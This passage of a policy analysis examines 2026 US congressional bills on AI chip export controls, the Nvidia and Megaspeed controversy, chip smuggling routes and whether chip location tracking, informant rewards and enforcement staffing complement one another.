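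The Senate text would give the US government 150 days, plus a single waiver of up to 90 days. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first deadline would fall on 31 May and the last on 29 August. Officials would have to issue the rules only if they certified that the ally had not aligned, that diplomacy was exhausted and that delay would cause material harm. An administration that preferred a looser deal might therefore be able to avoid issuing the rules by withholding the certification, unless the text forces a decision by the deadline. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April, by 36 votes to 8, set a 240-day limit and did not let officials use the waiver to accept weaker allied rules.

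*Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Industry insiders estimate that about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80, so SMIC needs about twice as many wafers for the same output. More machines are the obvious way to make up the difference, which is the best argument for the bill. But the machines already in China would keep working, so the bill would mostly slow expansion and have little effect on current output.

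The costs would fall on many buyers who have nothing to do with AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which cars and consumer electronics use, and it needs these machines to expand that production. The toolmakers would also lose revenue that helps pay for the research that keeps them ahead. China supplied 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and ASML's American and Japanese competitors depend on China even more. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chip tool market has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, and a wider ban would give foreign toolmakers' customers in China a stronger reason to switch to them.

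One change in the final talks partly addresses this criticism. An earlier text would have barred ASML's staff from servicing restricted machines in China. A pseudonymous lithography expert warned that a Chinese rival could then hire the local staff, take the machines apart and learn from them. Eastland reported that companies will instead need US permission for this work. They may still lose the contracts if Washington refuses, so the change mostly postpones the problem.

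The Dutch government and the European Union object to the MATCH Act. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The newsletter Amuse on X argues that Congress would weaken Trump's negotiating position by deciding in advance what an ally must concede. As evidence that flexible diplomacy works, it notes that Washington required American licences for two ASML models, and that the Dutch then updated their own rules and took over the licensing in 2024. But the example also helps the bill's supporters, because the Dutch acted after Washington had imposed its own licence requirement. The MATCH Act would write roughly that threat into law.

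### Lobbying before the election

Industry opposed all three bills. On 3 September, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in a letter to keep the tracking mandate out of the defence bill. They argued that "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology does harm, because foreign buyers would stop trusting it. They also said the MATCH Act would undermine American diplomacy. Roll Call described Anthropic as a notable exception among the AI companies.

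Their argument about trust is plausible but hard to test, because the letter's claim is about perception. The argument also became harder for Nvidia to make after the company announced on 30 November that it would require some customers abroad to use its own tracking software.

In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation in July, Rocco gave the supporters' view that the bills cover chips that reach China lawfully, chips smuggled there and the machines that would let China make its own. Beijing condemned the plan the same week. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, said that disrupting global supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

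On 23 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Schumer and Warren accused Trump of negotiating away export controls and called for votes on the bills. Kush Desai, a White House spokesperson, replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". He did not take a position on the bills in the statement.

### How the Nvidia controversy affected the bills

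On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The two are not related. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and had already been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. China denies the espionage allegations. Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship on 8 November, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed the board to reinstate him. He says he never gave Alice Huang confidential information. Reuters could not reach her for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

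On 9 November Banks and Warren cited the affair in a joint call to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defence bill, and Ricketts cited Megaspeed in support of the MATCH Act. The same day Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he would work to keep the chip provisions in the final version. Speaker Mike Johnson also came out in favour of chip restrictions that month. His support probably mattered more, because the House bill contained no such restrictions and House Republican leaders still controlled the negotiations.

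The elections also strengthened the supporters. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's handling of it. Republicans who wanted a moderate version had a reason to settle before the new Congress met in January.

Commerce also came under pressure after the Times reported that the department's agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November. The episode gave lawmakers a strong reason to bind the department by statute rather than trust it, whatever investigators conclude about Megaspeed.

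### The hearings and Scott's approval

Huang answered questions from two House committees in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to them the next day. Mast, whose committee had approved all three bills, afterwards accused Huang of "a willful blindness", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast also said that Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that makes video game chips.

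The Senate Banking Committee held its public hearing on 3 December. Scott, its chairman, had approved the chip measures shortly before the hearing began, so Huang's answers cannot have influenced that decision. Scott's opening statement suggests he was worried about evasion of the controls. He listed smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access as ways around them, and said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

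Huang told Scott that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He testified that Teter had told him in 2025 that Megaspeed was on Nvidia's "no sell" list. Some Megaspeed employees had not wanted Nvidia's representatives to examine their systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Nvidia said afterwards that the testimony had made its compliance with the law clear.

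Huang said in his written statement that America should always have the most advanced chips first, which was the principle of the GAIN AI Act. Banks challenged him, saying that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting that bill the previous year and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he did not recall the remark and did not know the details of the bill.

The committee's inquiry will continue after the negotiations end. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

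### Why these bills survived and others did not

Eastland's report of 4 December lists only the three bills as cleared. It does not mention the Remote Access Security Act, the SAFE Chips Act, the informant bill or the BLADE Act, another measure whose language lawmakers had circulated in November. A late addition was still possible. The AI OVERWATCH Act includes parts of the unsuccessful bills. It has its own remote access limits and, like the GAIN AI Act, requires Commerce to protect American supply.

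The three bills had advanced before the Nvidia scandal broke. Hindustan Times says that bills to curb sales of semiconductor technology to China had stalled for more than a year until then, but this is true only of floor votes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three by wide margins before the end of April, and Wicker had accepted them in July, more than three months before the Times report. The GAIN AI Act had no comparable House vote, so negotiators in 2025 could drop it without overruling a House committee.

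The White House's behaviour was probably the larger difference. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. In 2026 officials supplied language for the AI OVERWATCH Act and technical comments on the MATCH Act. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the bill's main ban matched his stated policy. The sponsors made the bill easier to accept by shortening the freeze to 18 months and, it seems, by following the January rule more closely.

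The scandal then weakened the lobby that had won the year before. Nvidia also had less money at stake in the short term. H200 sales in China were less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and it had told investors to expect nothing from China. ASML had much more to lose, and the Dutch government objected publicly, but its objections carry less weight in Congress than an American company's. The MATCH Act came through with only the servicing clause softened.

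### Whether the president will sign

The administration had not publicly stated its views when the bills entered the Senate package in July. On 11 November The Korea Times reported that Trump had not yet spoken in favour of them and that the White House's work on the texts did not amount to an endorsement. The reports from early December still mentioned no promise to sign the final bill and no threat to veto it.

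Analysts expected Trump to sign the bill. Darrell West of Brookings said on 3 December that Trump wanted the defence spending and would have to accept almost anything in the bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. He gave that figure before news of Scott's approval, which should make passage more likely.

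West's argument is good but not conclusive. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him within ten days. Congress would have less time for an override now. It ends on 3 January 2027, so if the bill reached Trump after about 22 December, his ten days to act on it would end after Congress did, and he could stop the bill by not signing it.

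## Whether these bills complement or replace chip tracking

If Trump signs the defence bill in the form that leaders cleared in December, Commerce will have to enforce both a limit on sales to China and a tracking mandate. It will have no informant programme, and American buyers will have priority only through certificates about supply. How well this combination works depends on how Chinese companies get chips. They can buy them under an American licence, buy them through a front company abroad, have someone buy them in the United States and smuggle them out, or rent them in a foreign data centre.

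| Route | Informant rewards | Buyer priority | Sales limits | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sale to China | Help if a seller or buyer lied | Acts before the sale | Act before the sale | Adds little, since the chip may lawfully be in China |
| Front company abroad | Can help before or after shipment | No effect | Help only if officials learn who owns the buyer | Can show that a chip has left its declared country |
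| Purchase inside the United States | Can help before or after shipment | No effect | Little effect | Helps only if makers equip chips sold at home |
| Renting abroad | Help if the rental breaks a rule | No effect | Help only if they cover remote access | Adds little, since the chip has not moved |

### Licensed sales

A ban is very effective when a seller applies for a license, because BIS only has to refuse the application and a company like Nvidia would risk far more than one order by ignoring the refusal. Buyer priority also applies at the licensing stage, but its effect depends on a shortage and on how critically officials read the seller's certificate.

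Chip tracking adds little once BIS has approved a sale to China. If a cloud company moved a server to a military laboratory in the same city, a check that shows only which country a chip is in would not detect the move. On-site audits could, if the Chinese government allowed them. An employee of the buyer might be the only realistic source of evidence, and would take a serious personal risk by reporting it.

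### Front companies abroad

The law already forbids most of these sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates a November 2023 rule that sales to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China need a licence, wherever the company is located. The problem is that the seller believes, or pretends to believe, that the buyer is Malaysian, and a stricter ban on sales to China does not help with that.

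A licence requirement for the transit country can help, and Commerce's November 2026 rule imposes one on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American parent if the seller reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exemption spares American cloud companies a lot of paperwork, but it gives smugglers a reason to set up an American company.

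This is the route on which tracking helps most. The usual kind of location check measures time. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server records how long the exchange took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to go both ways:

maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

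A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 500 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there to a Singapore server would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. Real networks are slower than this limit, so a compliant data centre with a poor connection might also fail the check.

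The location check also works only once someone installs the chip and switches it on, and by then the smuggler has probably been paid. The House version of the Chip Security Act would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, so the chips could keep running in China. A failed check would mainly help officials identify the original buyer and stop the next order. An informant, such as a warehouse worker, could report the scheme before the container left port.

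### Purchases inside the United States

A smuggler can buy servers from an American manufacturer and arrange the export separately. The manufacturer needs no licence because the sale looks domestic. The tracking mandate covers chips sent abroad, so the manufacturer might not have to put tracking software on these chips, and the smuggler certainly would not add it. Chipmakers could close this gap by putting the software on every chip they sell. Otherwise, a tracking mandate would give smugglers a reason to buy more in America.

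Informants are better placed here than anywhere else. The sales staff and freight agents are in the United States, where the informant bill's protection against retaliation would apply. The company that sold the servers also has assets, so Commerce could collect a fine if officials could show what the company knew.

### Renting abroad

A location check would not reveal that a Chinese company is renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be. BIS could still use a register of chips to identify data centres large enough to warrant questions about their customers. The mandate might eventually do more, because the amendment Huizenga (2026) drafted would have Commerce assess ways to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed".

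For now, control of remote access depends on the November rule. When applying its threshold of 12 million TPP, the rule combines data centres that are "linked" by shared computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese developer could not avoid the threshold by spreading one training run over ten connected sites, though unconnected sites might still stay below it. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centre operators may find it hard to distinguish these systems from a customer's other workloads.

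The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. A data centre that lost business could quote that advice in court. Congress therefore has more reason to codify this limit than limits on direct chip sales, where nobody doubts that BIS has the power.

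An informant could also help on this route, since an employee might know that a Singapore customer was fronting for a Chinese one.

### How known cases came to light

Documented cases are a biased sample because they leave out undetected schemes, but they still show what kind of evidence has been available.

| Case | What brought it to light | Tool most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Three smuggling cases reported in 2024, nearly 10,000 H100s | Press work | Tracking or an informant |
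| TSMC's chips for Huawei, 2024 | A technical teardown | An informant |
| Servers worth $390 million, Singapore, February 2025 | Arrests by Singapore authorities | Tracking or an informant |
| Super Micro servers, indictment of March 2026 | A criminal investigation whose origin is not public | Tracking that replicas cannot fool, or an informant |
| Nvidia B300 chips, Taiwan, September 2026 | Indictment of nine people in Taiwan | Tracking or an informant |
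| Earthmade servers, indictment of September 2026 | A criminal investigation whose origin is not public | An informant; tracking if the chips had carried it |

According to Grunewald, the three cases from 2024 involved chips worth about $230 million, and the evidence included interviews with smugglers, procurement records and warehouse visits. The people who talked to reporters might have talked to the Commerce Department for a reward, but rewards depend on fines, which many of their firms could not have paid.

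Tracking could not have detected the TSMC case, because TSMC made the chips to order and there was no exported Nvidia or AMD product to locate. A teardown like the one by TechInsights is possible only after the chips are in use.

The case involving Super Micro, an American server maker, suggests that audits can be deceived. Prosecutors say that an intermediary company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers travelled in unmarked boxes from the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China, with about $510 million worth going to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the defendants allegedly showed replica servers to inspectors, including an American one. A co-founder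 of Super Micro is among those charged and has pleaded not guilty.

A replica server could pass a physical count but would fail an electronic check that requires a signature from a real chip's key. If the allegations are true, the case favours electronic checks over the periodic site audits that the House version of the Chip Security Act would also accept. But even a monthly electronic check might have come after much of the $510 million shipment had gone, whereas the people who repacked the servers knew sooner.

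The case of Greg Lui, owner of the California company Earthmade Computer, involves both a purchase in the United States and a false buyer abroad. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, and of giving manufacturers false paperwork about the final users. One order of 27 servers with H100 chips, costing about $7.6 million, went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator then allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

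That order was about a fortieth of the alleged total (7.6 ÷ 300). If a location check had flagged an early order of that size, manufacturers could have refused the later ones. The email also suggests that people outside the ring had the kind of information an informant programme pays for.

Lui allegedly used a typical route, which *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds in four federal cases since 2025. None of the public accounts of the cases in the table credits a customs check with finding the chips. Nvidia says its own work with law enforcement has led to prosecutions (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*), so some cases may have begun with a company's report.

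Outsiders who work from records alone seem to find only a small part of the trade. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asian trade routes. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 540 chips, a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 alone.

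### What tips and tracking might catch together

Nobody knows how many schemes either tool would detect, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that tips alone would expose 20 of every 100 schemes, and tracking alone would expose 50. If the two are independent, meaning that a scheme's exposure by one says nothing about its chance of exposure by the other, the share exposed by at least one is:

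1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Together they would catch 60 schemes, ten more than tracking alone. They would not catch 70, because ten schemes would fall to both.

Independence is unlikely. Careless smugglers might leave chips running with their location software on and also quarrel with their staff. Suppose half of all schemes are careless, with a 30 percent chance of a tip and an 80 percent chance of detection by tracking, while the careful half face chances of 10 and 20 percent. The averages are still 20 and 50 percent, but the combined result falls:

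- Careless: 1 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 86 percent
- Careful: 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28 percent
- All schemes: (86 + 28) ÷ 2 = 57 percent

The combined share can instead rise if tips come mostly from places that tracking misses, such as purchases inside the United States. Suppose half of the schemes have a 10 percent chance of a tip and an 80 percent chance of detection by tracking, and the other half have chances of 30 and 20 percent. Tips and tracking together would then catch 82 percent of the first half and 44 percent of the second, or 63 percent overall. In these examples, the dependence between tips and tracking changes the combined share by only three percentage points. With average chances of 20 percent for tips and 50 percent for tracking, the combined share must be between 50 and 70 percent.

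Tracking could also make people less willing to report, because the informant bill would pay only for information that is new to Commerce. A warehouse worker who assumes that a location check has already exposed a scheme has less reason to risk reporting it. If tracking cut the share of schemes exposed by tips from 20 to 10 percent, tracking and tips together would catch 55 percent, still more than tracking alone.

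The calculation also understates the value of tips because it counts only detection. A failed location check shows that something is wrong with a chip, but it may take an insider to show what the American seller knew.

### Whether a sales ban makes smuggling pay better

A ban removes lawful supply without removing demand, so the price of smuggled chips should rise. Suppose that a smuggler loses the goods whenever officials detect a shipment, and that there are no fines or other costs. The smuggler breaks even when:

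share of shipments caught = 1 − (purchase price ÷ resale price)

- At 1.5 times the manufacturer's price, officials must catch 33 percent of shipments.
- At twice the price, they must catch 50 percent.
- At three times the price, they must catch 67 percent.

Collecting a fine of twice the purchase price for each shipment caught would lower the first two figures, which correspond to mark-ups that dealers in China already charge, to 14 and 25 percent. But shell companies will rarely pay such fines. Tracking also tends to reveal a diversion after the buyer has paid, so the smuggler may not lose the goods. Much of the deterrence therefore has to come from the threat of prison and the loss of future supply.

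In principle, then, a stricter ban makes tracking more necessary, but this applies less to the AI OVERWATCH Act. Washington already keeps Blackwell chips out of China, so writing that into law would not reduce today's lawful supply. The pressure to smuggle would come from the MATCH Act, which would slow the growth of China's own production, and the November rule, which restricts renting. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the price of smuggled chips in China jumps after that date, it will be good evidence that people are replacing rented chips with smuggled ones.

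A ban on chip sales to China could be worthwhile even if it increased smuggling. Suppose it stopped 400,000 legal chips and smuggling rose by a quarter, from 280,000 chips to 350,000. China would still get 330,000 fewer chips. The ban would fail only if smugglers could replace nearly all of the lost supply, and better tracking makes that less likely.

### Whether legal sales reduce smuggling

The best evidence for this claim comes from chip rentals. After BIS tightened its rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips, partly to serve Chinese customers remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) suggests there was little reason to smuggle chips when renting them out appeared to be legal, but adds that some of those chips probably went on to China too.

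The evidence from sales is weaker. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, even though Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to China for part of 2025. The H20 is a poor substitute for the chips people were smuggling. The Taiwanese case involved the B300, a Blackwell chip more powerful than the H200 that Washington now licenses. Legal H200 sales do little for a company that wants Blackwell chips or a military laboratory that cannot get a licence.

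The H200 sales might have been a better test of whether lawful sales displace smuggling if Beijing had not kept most of the chips out. To displace most smuggling, lawful sales would probably have to match smuggled chips in quality and quantity, which would defeat the purpose of the controls. Licensed sales also make enforcement harder, because finding an H200 in China is no longer evidence of a crime by itself. An investigator now has to match the chip to a licence, which would be easier with a register of serial numbers like the one the House tracking bill would allow.

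### Whether rewards or a larger BIS could do the job

Industry groups want Congress to pay for more enforcement before it requires new technology. Todd Tiahrt, the former congressman who opposes all three chip measures, similarly wrote in Townhall that the government should focus on prohibited buyers and the intermediaries who supply them.

More staff would help. In June 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald. If Congress funded the 65 overseas positions that the administration wants, there would be about 4,300 smuggled chips a year for each official, down from about 11,000, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. But officials would still have to decide which warehouses to visit, and the Super Micro allegations suggest that a visit can be staged. Informant rewards would give them better leads, though probably more often about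 large companies than about small brokers abroad.

Short selling already gives outside analysts one private incentive to look for export violations. Hindenburg Research, a short seller that profits when a company's share price falls, published allegations that Super Micro had supplied a distributor in Russia through a California entity. This incentive applies only to publicly listed companies, and few smugglers are listed.

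Chip tracking would in turn depend on enforcement staff. If Commerce tracked one million exported chips and 1 percent failed a location check each month for innocent reasons, such as a network fault, there would be 10,000 false alarms a month, or about 33 for each of BIS's 299 enforcement positions. Chips in the same data centre would often fail together, which would reduce the work, but someone would still have to call the data centre. A tracking mandate without more staff could leave BIS with more alerts than it can investigate.

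Informant rewards and enforcement staff are therefore poor substitutes for tracking when buyers use front companies, because what officials mainly lack in those cases is the chips' location. They can work better than tracking for purchases inside the United States and for any case that depends on what someone knew.

### The industry's objection and Nvidia's own requirement

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, saying it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). The industry also argues that remote checks would be impossible at some data centres because they run without an internet connection.

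The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a Washington policy group, objects to the mandate on security grounds. It compares the mandate to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s and that only one commercial phone used. It also says some ways of locating a device are easy to fool, including relying on the device to report its own location. That criticism is fair, but it applies less to checks that time a chip's reply, because the reply cannot arrive sooner than a signal can travel the distance.

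The comparison with the Clipper chip fits a hidden back door better than it fits the current bill. Commerce could accept audits or a company's regular attestation that it can account for its chips, and neither requires a new feature on the chip. Huizenga's amendment also starts with public consultation and an assessment of possible mechanisms, though a year is a short time to test any of them worldwide.

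The industry's warning about foreign customers' trust is more about the mandate than the technology. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but objects to the government requiring it.

Nvidia then adopted a tracking requirement of its own. Its Fleet Intelligence software began as an optional tool for managing data centres. In 2025 Nvidia stressed that customers would manage the data themselves and that its chips had no hardware tracking or kill switches. In early November 2026 the company reportedly began requiring the software for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking its official partner status. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The stated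 purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

The software works in two parts:

1. **Inventory.** The customer installs a small program on each server. It reads data on the chips' condition and use, without changing how they run, and sends the data to an online service run by Nvidia. The customer can view the machines grouped by location.
2. **Attestation.** The chip measures its own configuration and signs the result with a built-in certificate. Nvidia's servers compare the result with the expected values and return a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

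Attestation shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but it does not by itself show where the chip is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia could estimate which country a chip was in from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

The requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the mandate, had already quoted Nvidia as saying that software for location checks was "technically feasible to develop". The software now covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, but their owners agreed to install it, so its use there does not show that it would work against an owner who wanted to hide something.

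The trust objection is weaker too, because foreign cloud companies will now have to run American software that supports American government audits, whether or not Congress acts. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an American reseller with customers in Malaysia called the new export rules "another hurdle" but said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approved. His main worry was delay, though he is only one seller and wants the approvals.

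The software could not yet replace a legal mandate, for several reasons:

- **Older chips.** Fleet Intelligence supports the H100's generation and later ones, but Nvidia offers attestation only for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The Earthmade indictment concerns H100s, which the software can list but not attest, and older A100s, which it does not support.
- **Coverage.** By CNAS's figures, Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. Even if all 100,000 chips on the system were of these two types, they would be only about 2 percent of that total.
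- **Customers.** The requirement applies to companies that rent out chips. A broker that buys servers for an invented factory is not a neocloud, and buyers inside the United States are exempt.
- **Enforcement.** The company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could also drop the requirement when political attention fades, and it does not bind AMD.

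A statute could fix the last two weaknesses and part of the second, but older chips would probably need audits. According to Eastland, the Chip Security Act will accept inventory monitoring, so Nvidia may well ask officials to approve Fleet Intelligence as it stands. Commerce would then have to decide whether software that customers install, and can stop running, is enough to prevent diversion. It could be, if officials visited data centres that stopped reporting.
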